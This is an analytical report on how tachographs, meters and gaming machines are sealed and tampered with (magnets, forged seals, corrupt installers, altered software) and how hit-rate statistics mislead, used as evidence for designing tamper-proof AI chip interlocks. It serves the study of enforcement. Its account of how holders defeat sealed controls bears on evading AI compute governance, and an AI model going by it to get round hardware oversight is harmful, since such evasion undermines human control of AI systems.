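# Tampering with sealed enforcement devices in trucks, electricity meters and gaming machines, and what it suggests for AI chip interlocks

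## What a sealed enforcement device is and how tampering is counted

A sealed enforcement device records or limits what a piece of equipment does, and has seals so that the person who holds it cannot alter it unnoticed. The tachograph in a truck, for example, logs speed, distance and the driver's hours of work and rest, and inspectors use the log to enforce legal limits on driving time. Around six million vehicles carried a tachograph at the end of 2010, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011). Electricity meters do a similar job for utilities, as do approved control boards in gaming machines for gambling regulators.

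The problem in every case is that the device sits in a truck, basement or gaming hall belonging to a party that gains if it misreports. That party (the holder) is alone with the device for months at a time. The gain can be large. Staff costs make up 30 to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, by the Commission's figures, so a firm whose drivers work past the legal limit can undercut firms that obey it.

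### The parts

In a tachograph, a motion sensor connected to the gearbox produces a signal that represents speed or distance. A cable carries the signal to the vehicle unit in the cab, which contains a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two smart cards. The European Union's tachograph law, *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), provides for four types of card. A driver card identifies the driver and stores their activity, a company card lets the haulier download its own data, and a control card gives inspectors access to the data. The workshop card is the most sensitive, because it lets a technician activate the unit and set the vehicle parameters on which later readings depend.

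Before a tachograph model can be installed, a national authority must certify that it meets the legal requirements, which is called type approval. Only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install the device. An approved workshop is typically a private firm licensed to install, calibrate and seal tachographs. It seals the vulnerable connections, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox, puts its own mark on the seals, and must inspect the device at least every two years. If a mechanic has to break a seal to repair the truck, the vehicle must carry a written statement of when and why the seal was broken, and a workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

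Gaming machines are sealed in much the same way. The Illinois Gaming Board's *Integrity of Electronic Gaming Devices*, a state rule, requires the logic boards and program memory to sit in a locked area under evidence tape. An agent of the Board signs and dates the tape, and nobody may remove it unless an agent is present. The machine must also be able to communicate with a monitoring computer that the Board can access. So a public official applies the seal in Illinois, whereas in a European truck this is usually done by a private firm whose customer is the haulier.

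| Part | Truck | Electricity meter | Gaming machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Motion sensor at the gearbox | Current and voltage sensors | Bill and token acceptors |
| Link | Cable from sensor to vehicle unit | Internal wiring | Internal wiring |
| Recording or control unit | Vehicle unit | Processor and memory | Logic board and program memory |
| Identity card or key | Driver, company, workshop and control cards | Technician's password or key | Keys to the locked logic area |
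| Seal | Marked seals on components and connections | Seal on the cover | Signed and dated evidence tape |
| Installer | Approved workshop or vehicle maker | Utility technician or contractor | Technician, with a regulator's agent to apply the tape |
| Reporting channel | Downloads, roadside checks, short-range radio on newer models | Meter reader or data network | Link to a monitoring computer |

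Someone who wants a false result can attack any of these parts, or bypass the device by leaving it intact and routing the activity around it.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Interfering with a tamper-evident device leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is an everyday example, since anyone can tear it but putting it back is hard. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006), then head of a team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, insists that a seal is neither a lock nor an alarm. It does not seriously delay anyone or alert anyone at the time, and is useful only to the person who looks at it afterwards.

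Tamper-resistant devices make interference difficult or costly, as a safe does. This delays intruders, but a patient one with good tools may get through without leaving much visible evidence. Tamper-responsive devices react when they detect interference. For example, Paya's *Are PCI–PTS terminals tamper-resistant?*, a payment company's help page, describes shop card terminals that can erase their encryption keys, which leaves them inoperative. One product can combine all of these protections. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for a box that protects cryptographic keys, lists a holographic seal over the lid, switches that detect tampering, and baffles behind the vents to keep out foreign objects.

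Whether tampering is detected depends heavily on the inspector. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with quickly, using ordinary materials. They did no better than random guessing. Johnston thinks consumer packaging is badly designed, so the result does not transfer directly to the seals on a truck or a meter. But he reports related weaknesses among professional seal inspectors. Most have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and those who use electronic readers tend to believe the reader even when the seal is obviously damaged.

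GCSB's *Tamper Evident Seals* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, calls for a register of which seal is on which asset, because someone could otherwise swap a seal without security staff noticing. A tamper-responsive device relies less on inspectors, but a false alarm can disable an honest holder's equipment.

### Recorders, interlocks and who owns them

A tachograph records driving time and displays a warning when a driver reaches the maximum continuous driving time, but it does not stop the truck. An interlock stops equipment from running unless set conditions are met. Gaming machines contain some interlocks. Under the Illinois rule, for example, a machine locks the player out after a jackpot that requires a manual payout, until an attendant reactivates it.

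Inspectors can still catch a false record later by comparing it with other evidence, such as fuel receipts or toll data. Defeating an interlock, however, lets the holder use the equipment immediately, and discovering a broken seal a year later does not undo that use.

When the device is installed also matters. If the manufacturer builds it in at the factory, the designer can bury the connections, and a few sites handle the whole output. A retrofit is added to equipment already in service, one machine at a time, and usually creates joints that somebody can later undo. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) raises this concern about AI chips, since an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to separate from the chip.

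The party that holds a device does not always own it. A household holds an electricity meter that the utility normally owns. The utility loses money when the meter reads low, so it has a commercial reason to look for tampering. A haulier commonly owns both the truck and its tachograph. A false tachograph record harms other road users, competing firms and often the driver, but none of them is in a position to audit the device, so the job falls to public inspectors.

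People planning interlocks for AI chips look at this record because their device would also be in the possession of the party it constrains. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a processor that can block the chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or chip logic. Decades of experience with trucks, meters and gaming machines offer some evidence of how such defences hold up in practice.

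### Why the counts mislead

What one would like to know is prevalence, the true share of all devices that someone has tampered with. What authorities can usually supply is a hit rate, the share of inspected devices in which inspectors find tampering. The relation between them is:

hit rate = (share tampered among those inspected) × (chance that an inspection finds it)

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 trucks, 5,000 have tampered tachographs, so the prevalence of tampering is 5%. If police inspect 2,000 trucks chosen at random and miss no tampering, they find 100 cases, and the hit rate is also 5%.

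Police rarely choose trucks at random. If they stop trucks that look suspicious, and 400 of the 2,000 have tampered devices, the hit rate is 20%, four times prevalence. If they instead choose at random, but inspections detect only one in four tampered devices, they find 25 of the 100 cases and report 1.25%, a quarter of prevalence. If they target suspicious trucks and also miss three in four tampered devices, they find 100 of the 400 cases and report 5%. That figure matches prevalence only because the two errors happen to cancel, and a reader could not tell it from the result of a perfect random survey.

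The Commission ran into both problems in 2011 when it tried to estimate non-compliance across the European fleet. Because inspectors may pick suspicious trucks, it assumed that the rate of driving-time offences at roadside checks was twice the rate in the fleet. It made a smaller correction for tachograph offences, reasoning that many of them go undetected. Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but neither is based on a measurement. The Commission was also somewhat reassured that the selection bias is known and that EU law requires non-discriminatory checks, but knowing the direction of the bias does not establish its size.

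Detection can be low for mundane reasons. At the time, copying the data from a driver card took one to five minutes, while copying the fuller data from the vehicle unit could take 15 to 60. The Commission says officers often copied only the card data. Manipulation devices were also hard to see at the roadside, though a workshop could find them.

The formula leaves out false accusations. In another of Johnston's experiments, volunteers looked for counterfeits among impressions of clay seals. They knew that only a small minority were counterfeit, but they still called far too many impressions fake. If inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of honest holders, the random inspection of 2,000 trucks that found 25 real cases also produces 19 false accusations.

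Changes in the hit rate over time are no more reliable a guide to tampering than the hit rate itself. Suppose prevalence in the invented fleet halves to 2.5% while better training raises the chance of detection from one in four to three in four. The hit rate from random checks rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%, even though tampering has fallen. Better targeting has a similar effect. Newer tachographs help officers decide which trucks to stop by transmitting data such as sensor faults and power interruptions as the truck passes, though under the European Union's regulation the signal cannot lead to an automatic fine. If the hit rate rises after such a change, the reason may be only that officers are better at choosing which trucks to stop.

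The figures also depend on how tampering is defined. The Commission's tachograph offences include driving without a card, using a colleague's card and physically manipulating the equipment, but only the last is tampering with the device in the ordinary sense.

A hit rate is still useful. If false accusations are rare, 100 confirmed cases mean at least 100 tampered trucks. Estimating prevalence requires random selection and an independent check on what inspectors miss, such as a full workshop examination of a sample of trucks that passed at the roadside.

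### When tampering pays

A holder who simply weighs money against money will tamper when:

gain > cost of tampering + (chance of being caught × penalty)

with everything measured over the same period. The chance of being caught is a different number from the hit rate. In the invented fleet, targeted inspection reached 400 of the 5,000 tampered trucks and found 100 of them, so each tampering holder ran a 2% risk, even though the police could report a hit rate of 5%. If tampering brings in €1,000 after its cost, the penalty has to exceed €50,000 to make it a losing bet. If inspectors found every case among the trucks they stopped, the risk would rise to 8% and a penalty above €12,500 would do. A police force can have an impressive hit rate and deter almost nobody, simply because it inspects so few trucks.

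Real penalties in Europe were well below that. For the most serious infringements, the Commission's 2011 assessment found a fine of €58.23 in Malta, while four countries (Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland) could impose €5,000 or more. EU law required member states to check at least 3% of the days that drivers worked. Assuming again that a check finds tampering one time in four, the expected fine per working day is €37.50 at the €5,000 level and about 44 cents at the Maltese level. The higher amount might deter a driver who wants an extra half-hour, but the lower one would deter nobody. Even these figures are probably too high, because the 3% includes checks of records at a firm's premises, which don't require anyone to look at the truck.

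Besides imposing fines, some countries could immobilise the truck or imprison the offender, and either may matter far more to a haulier than €5,000. Holders also act on the risk they think they run, which may be quite different from the actual risk. And the inequality assumes that the same person receives the gain and bears the penalty. The Commission describes drivers who break the tachograph rules on their employer's instructions, in countries whose law provides a criminal penalty for the driver but no criminal liability for companies in general. A heavier penalty on the driver then does little to deter the firm that gave the order.

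## Europe's first digital tachographs, 2006 to 2011

European Union law limits how long a person may drive a heavy truck or a coach. The normal maximum is nine hours a day, or ten on certain days, and no more than 56 hours in a week or 90 hours in two consecutive weeks. Drivers must take a break after four and a half hours at the wheel and normally rest for at least eleven hours a day. An officer at the roadside can't tell whether a driver has followed these rules by looking at the vehicle, so enforcement depends on the tachograph.

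Until 2006, tachographs recorded with a stylus on a waxed paper disc. Digital tachographs became compulsory in vehicles registered after 1 May 2006, but owners did not have to convert older vehicles. At the end of 2010, a little over 1.5 million of the roughly six million vehicles with tachographs had a digital one, according to the European Commission's 2011 impact assessment.

### From gearbox to driver card

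In the digital system, the motion sensor encrypts the signal it sends along the cable to the vehicle unit, to stop anyone from substituting a false one. Encryption can't correct a bad measurement, though. If something prevents the sensor from detecting movement, the vehicle unit receives a properly encrypted signal that the truck is standing still.

The vehicle unit converts the signal into speed and distance, using settings that a workshop has entered for that truck, and attributes the driving to the holder of the card in the slot. A driver card stores at least 28 days of activity and is valid for five years, and the law allows each driver only one. The vehicle unit keeps a fuller record, where interference with the signal can leave odd traces, such as a truck that appears to stop instantly from full speed.

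The accuracy of the record also depends on two things that encryption does not protect: the sealed joint between the sensor and the gearbox, and the honesty of the technician who holds the workshop card. The card is valid for only a year.

### Anderson's warning

Eight years before the launch, the UK government paid for an independent review of the plans by Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. His 1998 report, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, began with how people were cheating the existing devices. It used a Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences (854 of drivers and 206 of operators).

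In 68% of the driver convictions and 71% of the operator convictions, the offender had exploited weak procedures rather than tampered with the equipment, for example by using the paper charts to make two drivers look like four. Interference with the power supply, cable, sensor signal or seals accounted for about a quarter of the driver convictions and a fifth of the operator convictions. Tampering with the recording head accounted for 5% and 7% respectively.

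Only six convictions involved radio-controlled devices hidden in the truck's wiring, yet Anderson reported intelligence that they were becoming widespread. Police could stop a speeding truck, fail to find the device, and then struggle in court because a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. The survey therefore reflects how easy offences were to prove more than how common they were. Informed people in the UK thought that perhaps 5 to 10% of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. When inspectors closely examined vehicles at certain operators, 20 to 40% showed signs of past tampering.

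Convictions for tampering with the supply had risen tenfold when tachographs moved from mechanical to electronic parts, which should have worried anyone who expected new technology to end tampering. A rotating cable tends to break if someone jams it, whereas an electrical pulse can just stop. Convictions also depend on how hard the police look, so tampering itself may not have risen tenfold, but the change of technology had clearly given cheats new ways to tamper.

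Anderson expected the digital system to repeat the experience on a larger scale. In the prototypes, the workshop and inspector cards relied on secrets common to the whole system, so a criminal who extracted them from one card could make any number of others, and he predicted wholesale forgery. He also expected that drivers would destroy cards to get rid of awkward records, that firms would hide hours by using a truck with a digital tachograph alongside one with a paper tachograph, and that criminals would sell fake units or units with altered program code.

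Anderson was also concerned that inspectors would lose evidence they relied on. A paper chart held a detailed speed trace and a handwritten starting point, and an officer could compare the recorded distance with the distance between the towns. In the UK, such checks caught most tampering. The new design kept the speed history for only 24 hours and recorded journey ends by region. He argued that the paper system degraded gradually under attack, because small inconsistencies gave officers a reason to look further, while a digital one would either indicate a violation or show nothing. He thought a breakdown in control could lead to many hundreds of deaths.

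### How the forecasts fared

When the report appeared, the technical specification was within weeks of type approval for a launch in 2000, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor (1998). The launch slipped by six years. The UK government told Parliament that it had secured an amendment requiring type approval to establish that the system could resist attempts to alter drivers' hours data (Hansard, 1998). Experts familiar with current tampering techniques would carry out the tests.

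The Commission's 2011 assessment does not mention the wave of forged cards, and it treats broken encryption mainly as a future danger. One possible reason is that the design had improved. Anderson had suspected that the "signatures" in the prototypes were really codes computed from a shared secret. But *Does Bob Go to Jail?*, a short conference talk (Anderson 2007), reports that criminal courts in Europe had been receiving digitally signed tachograph records since late 2006.

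Drivers who cheated used real cards instead. They could report a card lost or stolen and get another from a different country's authority, or borrow one from somebody who didn't need it. A messaging system called TACHOnet was supposed to let the authorities check for duplicates. In early 2011 Portugal and Denmark were still not connected to it, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of the queries it received.

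Anderson's other predictions were more accurate. For location, the digital units recorded only the country where a working day began and ended, and enforcement officers told the Commission that this had made their work harder. He had also predicted that older trucks would become more attractive. Commercial Motor later reported that some operators had delayed the switch to digital by renewing their fleets with paper-tachograph trucks just before the deadline.

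He had also complained that the proposals did not address attacks on the sensor's seal and left each manufacturer to decide how to protect the signal. The new system's best-known failure occurred at the sensor end of the cable.

### Magnets

At first the trade noticed few problems with digital tachographs. An official at the Freight Transport Association, a British industry body, told Commercial Motor that her advice centre had handled 30,000 queries in a year and she could not recall one that reported any.

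In late 2008, a Dutch television programme alleged that a magnet could stop the sensor from registering movement. De Jong (2008) reports in *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* that the story came out because a union member faced dismissal for refusing to use one. The union said the practice was widespread, though nearly all the officials de Jong spoke to thought it had exaggerated. The practice was risky as well as illegal, because a strong magnet could disturb the automatic gearbox or, reportedly, the signal for the anti-lock brakes. Anderson had seen the same indifference to safety in the 1990s, when drivers disabled a circuit that powered both the tachograph and the anti-lock braking system.

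The UK's Central Motorway Police Group found magnets on 30% of the foreign-registered trucks in its targeted checks in early 2010, according to Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010). Because the checks were targeted, the share among all foreign-registered trucks was probably lower, by an unknown amount.

In the same article a Freight Transport Association official said that "nobody predicted that digital tachographs could be so easily corrupted by a simple magnet". Anderson had not mentioned magnets, but the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had listed them in a 2007 report on attacks, along with alterations to the sensor's circuitry and devices inserted in the cable. By 2011 products for tampering with tachographs were on sale.

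*Fiddler on the hoof* (Sherrington, 2010) reports that the Commission had insisted on designing the tachograph itself, and that its design prevented manufacturers from eliminating magnetic interference. Asked whether anyone had known about the problem before production, a spokesman for one manufacturer replied that its product followed the European specification. That may well be true, and it could explain how such a basic weakness got through type approval. Testing against a specification can show that a device does what its designers asked for, but it won't reveal an attack they left out.

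### What nine million checks can tell

The main statistic in the Commission's 2011 assessment covers 2007 and 2008. Member states reported about 300,000 recording equipment offences in nine million roadside checks, and the Commission concluded from this that 3% of the trucks had misused or manipulated tachographs.

The figure can't serve as a failure rate for the digital tachograph. It counts offences, not trucks, and one driver can commit several. It also mixes card offences with physical tampering. And by the end of 2008 digital tachographs had been compulsory in new vehicles for less than three years, so most vehicles on the road still had paper ones.

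UK authorities reportedly found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20% of their roadside checks, several times the European average, according to figures that police and inspection bodies gave the Commission informally. Fraud or manipulation may have been more common among trucks on British roads, but British officers may also have been better at choosing which trucks to check or at detecting it. We can't separate these explanations without knowing how the officers selected vehicles.

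Two European associations of enforcement bodies, TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, estimated that interference with the sensor signal accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences. They also attributed about 40% of tachograph fraud to the fraudulent use of driver cards. If 30% of the 300,000 recorded offences involved sensor interference, that would be 90,000 offences, or one for every hundred checks. This estimate is rough, because the Commission says it had no data on the number of such frauds. The two percentages may also have different bases, since one refers to offences and the other to fraud.

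The Commission then tried to estimate how many vehicles across Europe were in breach at any time. It assumed that 5% of the fleet was breaking the driving-time and tachograph rules taken together, and 2% the tachograph rules in particular. It put the results at 180,000 and 45,000 vehicles. These numbers do not fit the assumptions:

| | Assumed share | Commission's result | Fleet size implied | Result for six million vehicles |
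| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All driving-time and tachograph rules | 5% | 180,000 | 3.6 million | 300,000 |
| Tachograph rules only | 2% | 45,000 | 2.25 million | 120,000 |

The lower figure is exactly a quarter of the higher one, and elsewhere the Commission says that roughly a quarter of offending vehicles break the tachograph rules. It may therefore have taken a quarter of 180,000 rather than applying the 2%, though that would not explain the 3.6 million. The Commission's own fleet size and percentages give 120,000 vehicles in breach of the tachograph rules, more than two and a half times the number it published. Since the 2% was itself an assumption, I would not put much weight on the corrected figure either.

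The Commission could say little more than that digital tachographs were "widely thought" to have reduced fraud. Police, enforcement authorities and hauliers generally believed this, and they may have been right, because the paper discs were very easy to falsify. But the Commission had only one set of national reports from the period since the launch, so it could not compare fraud before and after.

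### Seals that proved little

A seal is useful as evidence if it is hard to fake and if a break is hard to blame on anything but tampering. Tachograph seals in this period often met neither condition. European law set no common standard or minimum performance for them, and the Joint Research Centre found in 2010 that their quality varied greatly between countries. Some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold openly online, so an officer who saw an intact seal could not be sure that a workshop had fitted it.

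Some seals were also fragile, so anyone who broke one to cheat had a plausible excuse. Anderson had already noted in 1998 that steam cleaning often destroyed seals, and that some drivers could break a seal and repair it invisibly. He had urged a serious European effort to develop better seals.

The law exempted some newer devices from sealing, but many officers did not know this, and the Commission had heard of unnecessary "seals" being put on exempt devices just to avoid a fine. This made checks harder still, because an officer might be looking at a seal that had no legal meaning.

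The Commission proposed asking Europe's standards body to write a standard for seals. It rejected full type approval, partly because legal requirements might not keep up with technical progress. Better seals were more practical to introduce than other improvements because workshops already inspected every tachograph at least once every two years and could fit new seals to existing trucks then.

### Workshops with the wrong customers

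Better seals would not have stopped dishonest fitters. According to Anderson, fitters in the 1990s took bribes to attach seals so that the sensor could come loose without breaking anything. Corrupt fitters also set tachographs to record about 90% of the true speed. Prosecutors struggled to prove who was responsible because the seals belonged to the workshop rather than to individual fitters.

National authorities knew about this when they chose workshops for the digital system. They drew mostly on the existing network and tried to exclude workshops with a history of fraud. The Joint Research Centre estimated that around 30% had such a history, a high share for businesses the state had approved to keep the device secure, though the basis for the estimate is not clear from the Commission's account.

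Screening workshops before approval did not remove their financial incentive to please hauliers. The EU had about 9,000 approved workshops by 2011, and hauliers paid them for their work. A workshop that was honest when approved could later come to depend on one large customer. Some hauliers ran their own workshops and calibrated their own trucks. This seemed especially common in Germany, which had 4,176 workshops, compared with 493 in France.

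Ordinary audits were not good at catching this kind of fraud, because a workshop could have its paperwork in order and still have miscalibrated a truck the day before. The Dutch authorities used a better method. An inspector arrived right after a calibration and asked the workshop to repeat it. The two results should agree, so the inspector could test the work itself without relying on the records.

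The Commission wanted stricter audits and a ban on hauliers calibrating their own vehicles. Its estimates for auditing every workshop ranged from about €9 million to €20 million a year, which is small for a system covering six million vehicles. The Freight Transport Association was uneasy, according to Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters*. Its head of enforcement policy said the plans could take recalibration away from operators who did it in-house, when the UK was generally giving firms more responsibility for their own compliance. In-house calibration saves a reputable haulier time and money, but it also creates a conflict of interest that audits don't remove, because the haulier's own workshop certifies the device that constrains the haulier.

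### A night to remove the evidence

Roadside officers had limited time to find tampering and often little training. Downloading the vehicle unit's fuller record could take up to an hour, so many relied on the driver card instead. By 2009 only 20 of the 29 authorities in a study for the Commission had completed their officers' training on digital tachographs. Initial training lasted five hours in Estonia and 100 in Slovakia, and several authorities did not teach officers how to recognise fraud.

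The UK carried out most of its checks with 258 officers, while France used 3,500 and Germany 5,937. According to the study, the British officers succeeded because they were well trained and equipped. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three countries divided the work differently between agencies and headcounts give little information about what each officer did.

The simplest way to detect a magnet was to compare the tachograph record with what the truck had just done. In one English case, the tachograph showed no driving as the truck entered the check site, and examiners found a magnet on the sensor. Speeding was another sign, because interfering with the sensor could also disable the speed limiter. Police in Cornwall stopped a Hungarian driver who was doing 80 miles per hour, and examiners found that he had also used a magnet.

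Devices hidden in the wiring were harder to find. An officer often needed a workshop to take the truck apart, and workshops close at night. The Joint Research Centre described French cases in which officers stopped trucks at night and saw clear signs of fraud, but could not have the trucks examined until the next day. If the officers did not immobilise the truck, the driver had all night to remove the evidence.

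Such cases make immobilisation more important than it may look in a list of penalties. According to the European Commission's *Penalties for serious infringements against the social rules in road transport* (2009), only 15 of the 27 member states, not including France, told the Commission that their law explicitly provided for immobilisation.

### Fines from €58 to €30,000

France had the heaviest fine for manipulating a tachograph in the Commission's 2009 comparison, at up to €30,000, with a possible year in prison. The maximum for the same offence was €6,232 in Italy, €4,601 in Spain, €2,460 in Poland and €586 in Lithuania. Malta charged a flat €58.23 for any infringement. The Commission concluded that fines differed by as much as ten to one in extreme cases, although in its own figures France's maximum for manipulation was more than fifty times Lithuania's.

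Seven countries allowed prison sentences, some of them only when the offender had not paid the fine. In 18 countries, firms faced heavier penalties than drivers. Several countries graded offences in ways that are hard to defend. Estonia, Bulgaria and Lithuania set their lowest level of penalty for having two valid driver cards, which European guidelines classed as very serious, while Hungary set its highest for running out of printer paper.

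The law also let one country punish an offence committed in another, if nobody had already punished it. The Commission saw a perverse incentive in this, because a haulier might prefer to pay a small fine in a lenient country to avoid a large one elsewhere.

The penalties in two UK cases were well below the legal maximum. Falsifying tachograph records could bring a fine of up to £5,000 and two years in prison, as Sherrington reported. The driver whose truck showed no movement as it entered the check site paid £200, including costs. The driver caught at 80 miles per hour, who was also guilty of dangerous driving, received 16 weeks in prison and a 15-month driving ban.

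The head of the Road Haulage Association told Commercial Motor that foreign drivers often received only a £200 fixed penalty for the lesser offence of failing to keep a record. He said a British driver would probably lose his vocational licence, and the employer might lose its licence to operate trucks. He thought magnets were quite rare among British drivers. The threat to their livelihood could plausibly explain this. However, he spoke for British hauliers, and there is no British rate to compare with the police figure of 30%, which covered only foreign trucks.

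### A second source of motion data

The Commission responded in December 2009 by amending the technical specification. New sensors would have to resist magnetic fields better, and the vehicle unit would have to check the sensor's signal against at least one independent source of motion data, which could be satellite positioning, the mobile phone network or another moving part of the vehicle. If the gearbox sensor indicates that the truck is at rest while the other source shows it moving, the vehicle unit can record a conflict. A cheat would then have to falsify both sources consistently or interfere with the unit that compares them.

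Manufacturers had until 2012 to comply. Tachograph makers told Sherrington they would be ready, but truck makers doubted they could finish testing the new units in time.

The Commission expected the change to make manipulation more complicated but not impossible. The change would also spread slowly, since trucks lasted eight years on average. When the digital system was introduced, the Commission had ruled out retrofitting it to older vehicles with paper-based tachographs, because this would have been difficult or impossible in many old trucks. In 2011 it added that the cost would be drastic. Anderson had also found little demand for installing a different type of tachograph in an existing truck, which required custom engineering. One supplier had sold 19 such replacements in a year in which it repaired 20,000 units.

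Meanwhile, the vehicle unit had become a more attractive target because it now received both signals and checked whether they matched. Anyone who could change its software might not need to touch the sensor. Inspectors in the Netherlands and Belgium later found tachographs altered in this way.

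## Software-altered tachographs in Dutch and Belgian inspections

In December 2018 the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) warned the government that cheats had switched from magnets to altered software. A magnet works only while it sits on the sensor, where an officer who knows to look can find it, but altered software leaves nothing to find on the outside of the truck. ILT's *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg* ("Tachograph fraud stands in the way of enforcing driving and rest times") followed a criminal investigation that ILT ran with the police and public prosecutors in 2017 and 2018.

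The investigators had found altered circuit boards as well as altered software. ILT said that magnets and borrowed driver cards had been easy to detect, but that inspectors could see little or no sign of the newer alterations at the roadside and sometimes found them only after a long examination. ILT questioned whether the tachograph was still a reliable enforcement tool and concluded that it could no longer guarantee proper enforcement of the driving and rest rules. Euro Contrôle Route, the association of European enforcement bodies, had reached the same conclusion and raised it with the European Commission.

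Frederic Martin, who coordinates the Belgian police's work on tachograph manipulation, describes the sequence of cheating methods in the PlutonLogistics interview *Frederic Martin, ROADPOL*. Cheats first used magnets and other people's cards. They then turned to hardware, either adding a second source of pulses or altering the inside of the sensor that the vehicle unit relied on. Altered software came next. Drivers at first switched it on with a USB stick and later with a PIN code, which presumably left even less in the cab for an officer to find.

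### Five tachographs and their installer

ILT's investigators examined five altered tachographs. The trucks' owner had bought the tachographs, with the software already changed, from a company in Eastern Europe, and an approved Dutch installer had fitted them. The installer had to read out, calibrate and examine each tachograph and report the results to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The report had to include any manipulation he found, but he reported none.

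The British fitters who took bribes in the 1990s had to do bad work, such as attaching a seal so that the sensor could come loose, whereas the Dutch installer only had to keep quiet about the altered unit and could do everything else properly. The truck's papers would then have shown a recent calibration by an approved firm, which would have made the truck look more trustworthy than one without it.

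ILT said this kind of fraud involves the installer, the driver, the owner, and the dealer or manufacturer who supplies the device. The driver almost always has to do something to start the manipulation, and the owner almost always agrees to have the device fitted. ILT considered the installer's part crucial and thought that action against installers would reduce the use of altered tachographs. But Dutch law had no penalty for possessing one, which made installers and suppliers hard to prosecute. ILT had given prosecutors its file on the five units, but they had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

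Five units from one investigation show that a dishonest installer could get an altered device through the inspection that was supposed to catch it, but not how often installers did this.

The *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2019), a February letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, set out the infrastructure minister's response. She planned to let the authorities suspend or revoke the pass that technicians need to work on tachographs, and to phase out mobile workshops, which she considered more prone to fraud. In *Vragen van het lid Van Aalst (PVV) aan de Minister* (Van Aalst and Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga, 2019), Van Aalst, a member of parliament, blamed the problem on a lack of capacity at ILT and suggested that revoking passes would not solve it. The minister, Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga, replied that the problem lay first of all in how the tachograph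 functioned, and that revocation was part of the solution as a last resort for very serious offences.

In November 2019, the minister told the Tweede Kamer in a second letter that the new rules had taken effect on 15 June and that approval for mobile workshops would end on 1 January 2025. A technician who loses the pass can no longer do the job, which is probably a stronger threat than a fine the employer might pay. But it still depends on somebody finding the altered unit and proving that the technician knew about it.

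### Hit rates from 5% to 30%

The hit rates that ILT quoted varied by a factor of six.

| Check | Trucks inspected | Manipulation found | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch part of a Benelux check, reported April 2018 | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Zeeland, October 2017 | 222 | 11 | 5% |
| Checks reported by evofenedex, a Dutch business association, November 2017 | Not stated | Not stated | 6% |
| Belgium, May 2017 | Not stated | Not stated | 25% |
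| ILT's targeted inspections, 2017 | Not stated | Not stated | About 17% (one in six) |

The 10 trucks with manipulated tachographs came from a sample of only 33. If those 33 were drawn at random from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that group with manipulated tachographs would be about 17% to 47%. This uses Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. For the 11 trucks out of 222 in Zeeland, the interval is about 3% to 9%, which does not overlap with the first.

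Together, the two checks found 21 manipulated tachographs in 255 trucks, or about 8%. A random sample of 33 of those trucks would contain about three manipulated tachographs on average, and fewer than one in 20,000 such samples would contain ten or more. Chance alone therefore does not explain the gap between the two checks.

The most likely explanation is that inspectors chose the trucks differently, examined them differently, or both. Joint Benelux checks were small. One in September 2016 covered 57 trucks and buses in three countries, with inspectors from the partner countries at every site, according to news.belgium.be's *Grote controle van internationaal wegvervoer door Benelux-inspectiediensten*. In another joint check, also announced on news.belgium.be, inspectors looked specifically for tachograph fraud. If the check reported in April 2018 worked the same way, a group of specialists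 spent a day on a few dozen trucks, and a high hit rate would be expected.

There is also some doubt about the figure of 10 in 33. ILT cites a news item for it, but that item's web address mentions a fifth of the inspected trucks being in violation. Both numbers can be right if the fifth covers all three countries and the Dutch sites had a higher rate of violations than the others. If the fifth covers only the Dutch trucks, the figure of 10 in 33 is too high.

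The one-in-six figure appears in *Vragen van de leden Jetten (D66) en Laçin (SP) aan de Minister* (Jetten, Laçin and Schultz van Haegen-Maas Geesteranus, 2017), a written exchange between two members of parliament and the infrastructure minister at the time. The members asked about an ILT estimate that perhaps thousands of vehicles with manipulated software were driving in the Netherlands. The minister did not confirm the estimate. She replied that ILT found some form of manipulation in about one in six vehicles it inspected, but that this rate could not be used to estimate the total extent because the inspections were targeted. ILT repeated the one-in-six figure without her caveat in 2018, when it argued that enforcement was failing.

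ILT acknowledged that the reports behind the other percentages did not distinguish between simple and advanced fraud. A truck with a magnet therefore counts the same as one with altered software, and none of the figures measures how common altered software was, even among the trucks inspected.

Figures from elsewhere in Europe vary even more. The European Transport Safety Council reported in *HGVs* (2016) that German inspectors checked the tachograph records of 22,000 trucks in 2015 and found signs of manipulation in 5,533, or 25%. The inspecting agency didn't specify how the devices had been altered. In October 2020 the police forces in ROADPOL, the European traffic police network, checked 206,304 trucks in a coordinated operation and found 321 cases of tachograph manipulation, or 0.16% (ROADPOL 2021). This 160-fold difference is surely due at least partly to how the trucks were inspected.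 The German inspectors were looking at tachograph records, while the ROADPOL forces were also checking speed, seat belts, loads and brakes, and probably spent little time on most tachographs.

### The cycle of detection and concealment

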